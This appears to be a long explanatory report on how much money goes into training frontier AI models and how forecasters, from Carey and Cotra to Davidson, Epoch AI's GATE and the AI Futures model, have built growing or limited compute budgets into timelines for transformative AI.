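News reports often give much larger sums than $400 million, because they count other things.

| What the figure covers | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, charged for the value its hardware lost | GPT-4, 2023 | $40 million |
| Buying the hardware for that run | GPT-4, 2023 | $800 million |
| Final training runs of released models | OpenAI, 2024 | $500 million |
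| All compute for research and training | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion |
| All compute in a year, including customers' use | OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion |
| The same | OpenAI, 2026, expected | $50 billion |
| Building one very large data centre | New Carlisle, Indiana | $35 billion |
| Planned investment over many years | OpenAI, 2025 | $1.4 trillion |

A final training run uses only a small part of what a developer spends on compute for research. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. They found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before selling shares: 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. The OpenAI figures are less reliable because they come from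 documents that investors saw before the end of 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

A developer's yearly bill also covers the computing that customers use. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's computing costs would reach $50 billion in 2026, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is an average of 2.3-fold growth a year, very close to the growth in the cost of a single run. Growth has recently been faster, with the 2026 figure about three times the 2025 bill.

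Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and about half to serve customers. This matches the recommended split in the formula for training and running compute if a is 1, although research includes much more than training. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* puts research and development spending at $19 billion in 2025. That is more than OpenAI's whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as salaries.

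Anthropic's accounts show how sales can pay for training. The company published its finances in October 2026, before a planned share sale. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware, its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 amount, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Revenue in the same half-year was $16.29 billion, which left $13.9 billion after the cost of serving customers for training and everything else. A year earlier, Anthropic had kept only 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs.

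Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, but still had an operating loss for the half-year. One good quarter is not much evidence that training on this scale pays for itself in the long run, especially as the company has already ordered far more computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

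Data-centre investment is larger still, because a company that builds a data centre pays upfront for years of use by many customers. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity when its revenue was about $13 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to things such as recommending posts and advertisements, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

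For a forecast about training, the budget B is the cost of one run, and using another figure can shift the forecast date by years. OpenAI's 2024 compute bill, about $7 billion, was some 17 times the $400 million cost of training GPT-4.5. Prices falling by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year would take nearly nine years to make up that difference. Using the $1.4 trillion commitment instead of the cost of that run would produce an error of about 25 years.

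## How did forecasters first build growing budgets into their models?

Forecasters began to model growing AI budgets after OpenAI showed in 2018 how fast the largest training runs were expanding. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, considered what would happen when nobody could pay for further growth. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published one of the first detailed forecasts with a growing budget. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from $1 billion in 2025 to hundreds of billions in the 2040s. Freezing the budget at $1 billion would delay her median date by about 11 years.

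### Carey's spending limits

To find out when the growth OpenAI had measured would become unaffordable, Carey needed to know how fast the cost of the largest experiment was rising, how much it already cost, and the most that anyone would pay. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so he concluded that the cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His formula is slightly wrong. Subtracting the rate of price decline from the rate of computation growth gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, which makes his end dates three to six months earlier.

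Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but he thought Google's own costs were probably a tenth of that. He assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He assumed that the US government would spend at most 1% of annual GDP, or $200 billion.

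On these figures, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five to six. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years, for a total of ten at most. It could continue much longer only if the economy grew at least tenfold a year. Carey stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more confident, and told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology.

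The trend ended well before spending reached Carey's limits. In 2022 Epoch AI noted evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. If costs had risen as Carey projected, GPT-4's final training run would have cost more than $20 billion instead of about $40 million. Carey was right that tenfold growth could not last, but developers slowed down when his limit for a company was still 500 times what they were paying. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, spending would not reach $20 billion until about 2030.

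### What could developers train before the money ran out?

Carey also asked which brain-based milestones the trend would pass first. For one milestone, he multiplied estimates of the brain's computing speed by the 18 years it takes to grow up. An AI trained with that much computation should be able to do what an 18-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Another milestone was 300 years of brain computation, because a person playing one game an hour would take about that long to play the 2.5 million games AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman.

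The table converts his figures to FLOP.

| Milestone | FLOP | When the trend would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years at Moravec's estimate of the brain | 2 × 10^22 | Already passed |
| 18 years at the median estimate, 10^18 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^26 | Within 3.5 years |
| 300 years at the median estimate | 9 × 10^27 | About 14 months later |
| 18 years of a metabolome simulation | 6 × 10^33 | Not before spending hits its limit |
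| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Not before spending hits its limit |

Carey guessed that human-level AI would take less computation than the evolution of nervous systems, because people can supply most of the learning algorithm. He was unsure whether it would take more or less than the 300-year milestone. General intelligence probably requires more examples than Go does, but an AI can start with existing knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not have. Simulating a brain may also take more computation than is needed to do what the brain does.

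At the median estimate, the 18-year milestone is close to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The largest known run therefore came near it in 2025, three or four years later than OpenAI's trend implied. The 2019 post *On AI and Compute* favored Kurzweil's lower estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, on the grounds that the higher figures measure the computation needed to simulate a physical brain, not the useful computing the brain does. At that lower rate, eighteen years of computing takes about 10^25 FLOP, which the post estimated would cost roughly $700 million in late 2019. Its author expected a project of that size within five years, even if growth slowed. Four years later, GPT-4 used about twice as much computation for less than a tenth of the money.

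### Garfinkel's case for longer forecasts

Many people took OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that it supports the opposite conclusion just as well. People already knew what AI systems could do, so if this progress had taken far more computation than they had assumed, they must have overestimated how much progress a given increase in computation brings. He argued that they had also overestimated how long the increases could continue. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon and people to be disappointed with how far AI had come by then.

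He considered this the default interpretation because people usually reach it in other fields where research spending rises quickly. People in the pharmaceutical industry, for example, worry that drug discovery has only kept a steady pace despite exponentially growing budgets. Anyone who treats AI differently should have a good reason.

Garfinkel's argument works best against a forecaster who extrapolates from the abilities of past AI systems. If a forecaster instead estimates the required computation, R, from the brain, faster growth in computation brings the crossing date forward. Garfinkel accepted this in a note, supposing that AI might reach the threshold in five years instead of ten. But the forecaster would have to show that the estimate of R is sound, that developers will reach R before growth stops, and that having this much computation is nearly enough for human-level AI. Garfinkel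 doubted that anyone could make all three claims convincing. The third is close to the claim about hardware that McCarthy had rejected in 1976.

*On AI and Compute* answered him by treating an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute was higher than people had thought and capability was the same, the algorithms must be worse than they had thought. But nobody can measure capability precisely, so people may have underestimated capability instead. The author agreed that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality was probably the right default, but didn't think this justified predicting a later date for human-level AI.

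A temporary rise in spending helps more when the compute gap is small. By Carey's figures, raising spending from $10 million to $20 billion closes 3.3 orders of magnitude. That could cover nearly all of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the 18-year milestone, which was about 3.6 orders at the median estimate. The metabolome milestone was 10.6 orders above AlphaGo Zero. Falling prices would have to close the remaining seven, which would take almost 30 years even at Carey's faster rate.

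Garfinkel also pointed out that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher, as Moravec had suggested to Hanson in 1998, those measurements are of little use for predicting it. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew more slowly after 2018, as Garfinkel expected, but still increased about fourfold a year. In 2022, Cotra judged that deep learning had kept improving with scale.

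### Cotra's requirement

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, which she defines as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called the report the forecast he found most informative, although he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

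The first step is to estimate how much computation training such a model would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated this from biology in six ways, called "biological anchors". The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor uses all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain, and use the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much data it needs. The genome anchor is similar but gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

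The neural network anchors differ in their "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might take years to show results. Cotra considered lengths from one second to about 30 years, and thought this was the largest uncertainty in her forecast. Epoch AI summarises her estimates as follows.

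| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is much too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that models in 2020 were already large enough to be transformative, which they clearly weren't.

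### Algorithms and prices

The second step allows for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed. Cotra's main evidence was an OpenAI study in which the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not yet for transformative AI. She also capped the total improvement for each anchor. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation.

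Cotra based her estimate of the price of computation on a V100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and running at a third of its top speed. That gives roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and she projected 4 × 10^17 for 2025. She assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years and then level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. This rate was a compromise between the slower recent decline and an older, faster trend that had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware. She thought an expert could prove these estimates wrong more easily than any others in her report.

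### From $1 billion to 1% of GDP

The final step is to estimate willingness to spend, the most that anyone would pay for the computation of a single training run in a given year. Cotra forecast that it would rise rapidly until 2025, then more slowly up to a ceiling.

She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which meant doubling the cost about every six months from 2020. She thought this fit the recent pace and the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought enthusiasm for deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that brought in little revenue. She guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models for $2 million to $8 million, several times the cost of the largest published one.

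Cotra based her estimate of spending after 2025 on what a company could raise for a project that promised transformative AI. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash, and their market values were around ten times as high. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, and she expected these companies to grow if AI kept improving. A project in 2040 could then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. She set the final training run at $100 billion because salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the project's total cost to 2 to 10 times that of the run.

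For spending to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it must double 6.6 times, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", and Epoch AI's summary also gives two. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model and reports that Cotra confirmed it as the doubling time from 2025 onwards, but it also quotes Cotra's two-year figure for 2025 to 2040. Both doubling times are reasonable roundings of 2.3, and the choice makes little difference to Cotra's median date because spending reaches the ceiling before then either way.

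The ceiling is 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra assumed this GDP would grow 3% a year, about the US average over recent decades. The table shows both versions of the path. Both use Carey's figure of $200 billion for 1% of US GDP in 2018, and in both, spending grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling.

| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
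| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $250 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $290 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $330 billion |
| 2040 | $180 billion | $64 billion | $380 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $260 billion | $440 billion |
| 2050 | $520 billion | $520 billion | $520 billion |

Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042 on the faster path and 2047 on the slower one. After that it grows only as fast as the economy.

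Cotra based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which she said cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and on the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years. These average about 0.3% and 0.9% of GDP a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives similar figures for the peak years, 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. A ceiling of 1% for a single training run is therefore slightly more than the United States spent on either programme in its most expensive year, and Cotra's forecast has the country reaching it every year from the 2040s on. Carey's figure of 1% for the Manhattan Project is higher, apparently because it compares three years of costs with one year of GDP.

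### Cotra's forecast with a frozen budget

Cotra's model gives a 10% chance that a developer can afford to train transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded her median to 2050. To isolate the effect of spending, the following calculation holds the budget constant and simplifies her other assumptions so that prices and compute requirements each halve every 2.5 years.

In 2052 the growing budget stands at about $550 billion, 2.7 orders of magnitude more than $1 billion. If the budget stays at $1 billion from 2025 on, falling prices and better algorithms have to make up the difference. Together they gain 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, so this takes

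2.7 / 0.24 = 11 years,

and the median moves to 2063. A budget frozen at its 2020 level of about $5 million, the middle of Cotra's range for unpublished models, is five orders too small in 2052 and delays the median by 21 years.

| Budget for the largest run | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growing budget | 2031 | 2052 | 47% |
| $1 billion from 2025 on | 2035 | 2063 | About 25% |
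| $5 million from 2020 on | 2044 | 2073 | 10–15% |

The last column is calculated by matching each year under the constant budget to the year when the growing budget buys the same effective compute. For example, a constant $1 billion buys as much in 2050 as the growing budget buys in 2040. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave about 15% by 2036 and 47% by 2050, and linear interpolation between them gives roughly 25% by 2040.

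The dates for the frozen budgets are probably too early, because Cotra limits how far prices can fall and how much algorithms can improve. If algorithms stopped improving in 2052, a $1 billion budget would not be enough until about 2075, and a $5 million budget would never be enough because prices would stop falling first.

Until spending reaches its ceiling, it contributes more to Cotra's forecast than either falling hardware prices or better algorithms. Doubling the budget every two years adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.12 each for prices and algorithms in the simplified calculation. The compute requirement is much more uncertain than the budget. Her anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one raises the requirement by 2.5 orders. Freezing the budget at $1 billion would reduce the compute available in 2052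 by slightly more than that.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important change was to lower the bar for what the AI has to do, and spending had little to do with the shift. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, since faster AI progress would soon lead to the rest. Such a model might also need only short-horizon training, because researchers can quickly test whether a piece of code works.

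She also corrected the price of computation. Her starting figure was based on a chip that would soon be replaced by a model two to three times better, rental prices two to three times what large companies pay, and chips running at a third of their top speed, when developers were now reaching about half. These corrections raised FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025. In the simplified calculation, this increase alone makes the median about four years earlier.

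After a market downturn that hit technology companies hard, however, she thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was a little less likely than before. She noted that, in the longer term, profitable AI products could attract more investment than her trendlines allowed for.

Commenters asked Cotra why her new forecast gave a much smaller chance of transformative AI per year in the 2040s than in the late 2030s. She replied that spending was rising quickly because it had started from a low level. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she argued, developers would already be paying tens of billions for a training run and would struggle to keep increasing spending, so the cumulative chance would grow more slowly. Carey had made the same argument about the early 2020s.

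### The superforecasters' budgets

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts predicted developments related to catastrophic risks. Several questions overlapped with the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, who wrote the comparison together with the institute, put the superforecasters' answers into the model and left Cotra's training requirements unchanged.

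The superforecasters expected far less spending than Cotra did. Their median for the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years. The "most aggressive" row in the table combines the highest spending, lowest prices and fastest algorithmic progress they considered plausible, and the "most conservative" row combines the opposite extremes. The amounts for 2050 follow from the doubling times.

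| Inputs | Largest run in 2024 or 2025 | Spending doubles every | Largest run in 2050 | Affordable by 2030 | Affordable by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 2–2.5 years | $520 billion | 8% | 46–47% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | $70 million | 6.7 years | $1 billion | 6% | 32% |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | 8.4 years | $300 million | 3% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | $10 million | 11.2 years | $50 million | 1% | 7% |

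Even the most aggressive forecast puts 2050 spending at the level Cotra expected for 2025. With the median inputs, the model's date for transformative AI moves from about 2050 to about 2090.

Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest reason for the difference. In the simplified calculation, replacing only Cotra's spending path with the superforecasters' median lowers the chance by 2050 from 47% to about 22%, close to the 20% that all their inputs give together. Their other forecasts partly cancel out, because they expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, which is slower than Cotra expected, and compute requirements to halve every 1.6 years, which is faster.

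The superforecasters with low spending forecasts mostly multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor. Some thought that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, or cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger ones. One team cited Carey's post and reasoned that a trend that would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 had to end soon. That is a good argument against tenfold yearly growth, but it can't justify a forecast of $35 million, because Carey's limit for a single company is nearly 600 times higher. Superforecasters with higher forecasts started from company budgets, past megaprojects and competition between wealthy developers, much as Cotra had.

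GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, passing the median forecast for 2024 more than a year early. GPT-4.5 cost almost three times the most aggressive forecast for 2024, even if we assume it cost $200 million, half the estimate based on rental prices. Grok 4's estimated cost of $425 million in 2025 exceeds the median forecast for 2050.

But low budgets explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. With their median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, although that question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output grows more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. Most of them probably didn't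 accept Cotra's assumption that enough training compute leads to transformative AI, so a larger budget would have changed their dates much less than it changes hers.

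## What happens to the forecasts if spending speeds up or stops growing?

A thousandfold gap in training compute closes in 4.6 years if compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, but takes about 20 years to close if the budget stops growing and only price-performance improves. Cotra set her spending path in advance, so her model can't show whether successful AI products would attract more money or a disappointment would cut it off. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI later built models in which spending responds to what AI can do. Since 2025, other forecasters have considered what happens when money, chips or electricity run short.

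### Davidson's wake-up rule

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of algorithm quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. He splits the dollars further:

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × share going to the largest run.

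Both factors grow faster once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson estimates that about half of the world's $100 trillion GDP is paid to workers, so 6% of that pay is about $3 trillion a year.

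Davidson guessed that world spending on compute doubles about every three years after the wake-up. He based this on the growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The share going to the largest run rises much faster, until it reaches a cap. In 2023 he thought this share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could grow only by a further factor of 10 to 100. Once the share reaches its cap, spending on the largest run grows only as fast as world spending on compute, and it stops growing at about 1% of world GDP. That is roughly $1 trillion, about four times Cotra's ceiling. In his simulations, AI usually automates all cognitive work before anyone spends that much.

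Davidson gives two conflicting growth rates for the rising share, threefold a year and 72% a year. His percentages are continuous growth rates, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or about 2.05, a year. The lower rate fits his totals better, because effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and about 0.4 afterwards, and the difference of 0.3 is one doubling. At the lower rate, the budget for the largest run grows by 0.41 orders of magnitude a year after the wake-up and by 0.10 once the share stops rising.

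Developers were already raising their budgets almost that fast. Cottier and colleagues report that budgets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, or 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks during that period. Either investors woke up much earlier than his rule assumes, or budgets can grow this quickly without a wake-up.

More money also makes computers improve faster in this model. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending was growing about 5% a year, and he expects yearly spending to grow 17% a year after the wake-up. Because the new money adds to decades of earlier spending, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the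 largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

Davidson's best guess is that AI would take five years to go from 20% to full automation if the gap between them is four orders of magnitude. His full model gives 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the economy. His median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives with the same training requirements. Higher spending explains only part of the ten-year difference, because he also added AI's contribution to research and the option of using a lot of compute to run the AI.

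The rule sets how fast investment grows but doesn't specify where the money comes from. Davidson says it could come from AI companies' revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, and that he modelled neither in detail. He has acknowledged that leaving out firms' incentives to invest is a significant weakness. If AI companies can't keep enough of the value they create, he thinks they may be unable to spend much more than, say, $5 billion on a training run, even after many investors have recognised AI's economic potential.

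The date of the wake-up also depends on a questionable calculation. The model's code derives the compute needed for small amounts of automation from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. If a user raises the requirement for full automation a thousandfold but leaves the 20% figure unchanged, the code lowers the requirement for 6%, and the wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier on Davidson's best-guess settings. Investors have no good reason to arrive sooner, because the early tasks haven't become any easier.

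### GATE's far-sighted planner

Davidson's investors react to AI that already exists, while those in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) look ahead. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) covers the whole world economy. A single "social planner" divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment, aiming to make consumption over time as valuable as possible.

Each round of the model described in *GATE* (2025) begins with investment. The planner buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research on hardware and algorithms. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, while better chips improve only new purchases. The planner uses part of the resulting effective compute to train AI, and more training lets AI automate more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers", which produce output together with people, machines and natural resources. The planner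 then invests part of the larger output in the next round. Building computing capacity quickly costs extra, research has diminishing returns, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy.

Income from automation pays for later chips and factories, but the planner invests heavily before that income arrives. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the world's pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. Much of that would go to AI under full automation, so achieving full automation sooner is worth a huge sum. They report that, with the default settings, the best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres is only now approaching $1 trillion a year.

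Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with two optional changes. In one, developers capture only a fraction of the benefits of their research, which barely affects the initial investment. In the other, investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment still starts at about 15% of world output. Possible explanations for the remaining gap include future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks. Investors may also see a flaw in the model that Potlogea and Ho have missed. They can't tell which explanation matters most, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

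The GATE model is weak evidence about future spending. Its planner can redirect a quarter of the world's output and count every benefit, whereas a company has to persuade lenders and then stop rivals from taking its customers. Potlogea and Ho also consider the growth that accompanies this spending, 23% a year by 2027, extremely unlikely. If that growth is implausible, so is the investment. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. The model is more useful for showing why budgets might rise before revenue does than for estimating the budget in a particular year.

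Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Epoch AI published, thought GATE modelled the path from automation income to new chip factories better than earlier work. But he thought it effectively ignored AI that is faster or better than people at research. Such AI might speed up the construction of chip factories or find a way around the existing supply chain. He also noted that the model doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and running AI, although he believed experiments used more than either.

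The economist Ben Golub questioned the use of a fixed number for how far AI can make up for scarce human work. AI may assist experienced staff at first and later supervise or replace them, which should change the number. He also wanted to see the effects of investment taxes and subsidies, which the planner never faces. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, firms may even invest too much to secure a monopoly. Real budgets could then exceed what is best for society, the opposite of the problem Potlogea and Ho were trying to explain.

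### Compute growth in the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 returns to a path set in advance, using projections of the leading AI company's compute and number of researchers over time as inputs. According to the paper, there is a significant chance that growth will slow in the near future because of limits on chip production, investment, hiring or energy.

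The new model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a leading company's programmers, about five years later than its April 2025 predecessor did. About one year of the difference comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff. Another comes from treating the compute needed for experiments as a limit on software research, which the older model left out. The largest part, about two years, comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate coding completely.

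The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, so AI's success can't raise the compute budget as it does in GATE. Eli Lifland, a co-author, corrects for this by hand, raising the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might by then be speeding up hardware design and manufacturing.

### How high could spending go?

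Forecasters have proposed very different limits on spending for a single training run. The table shows when spending would reach each limit if it grew 2.4-fold a year from the estimated $425 million for Grok 4 in mid-2025 and GDP grew 3% a year.

| Limit on one training run | Amount when reached | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's case in which AI firms can't capture the value | $5 billion | 2028 |
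| Carey's limit for a company | $20 billion | 2030 |
| Cotra's 1% of the largest economy's GDP | $320 billion | 2033 |
| Davidson's 1% of world GDP | $1.4 trillion | 2034 |

The dates are sensitive to the growth rate. An earlier Epoch AI model, which linked training budgets to projected world output, used a range of 26% to 151% a year for growth in spending from 2015 to 2022. At the bottom of that range, a training run wouldn't cost $20 billion until 2042. Growth since 2022 has been much closer to the top of the range.

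Limits based on GDP are too high to constrain a single training run this decade, but they might already constrain the AI industry as a whole, whose investment in chips and data centres is close to 1% of world output. If that investment stopped growing, the largest run could still grow by taking a bigger share of it, as in Davidson's rule. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about 20 times the amount charged to the final run for using it. At the same ratio, a $425 million run needs about $8.5 billion of hardware, or roughly 1% of a year's investment at the current pace. The largest run could therefore grow about a hundredfold before it needed a full year's worth of the industry's new hardware, which would take just over five years at 2.4-fold growth a year. In practice it could grow less than that, because developers need much of their hardware to serve paying customers.

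Investors may stop increasing their spending if revenue disappoints. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. The arithmetic is plausible, since price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year would improve about a thousandfold from 2029 to 2050, slightly less than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The post predicts that developers will run out of natural text for training around the time funding slows, so extra money might also buy less progress.

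It is unclear whether the commercial success will come, but revenue has been growing faster than the cost of training. *AI Futures* cites data showing that the leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue, growing 4.1-fold a year. Extended to the end of 2031, that trend reaches $100 trillion, as much as the world economy produced a few years ago. The paper acknowledges that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. But even two or three more years of such growth would let companies pay for much larger training runs from their own income. Anthropic's sales grew faster than the 4.1-fold trend in the first half of 2026.

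A developer with enough money may still be unable to get the computers, because supplies of electric power and chips are limited. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI's commitments come to about $47 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, spending $1 trillion a year would add 21 to 31 gigawatts of data centres annually, all needing electricity and chips. Until new chip factories are ready, some of the extra money goes into higher prices.

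Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, published in September 2025, concludes that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all feasibly continue until 2030, though it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break. OpenAI expects to triple its computing bill in 2026, and Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing. These plans also support a forecast of continued growth for a few years, but a company can renegotiate or cancel them if its revenue falls short. *AI 2030* conflicts little with the post *Slowdown After 2028*, which predicts that funding will run short only at the very end of the period Epoch AI examined.

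### A forecast with slower compute growth

A slowdown in compute could delay AI by more than the loss of hardware alone would, because researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built this effect into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measured AI's progress by its "time horizon", a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

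In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

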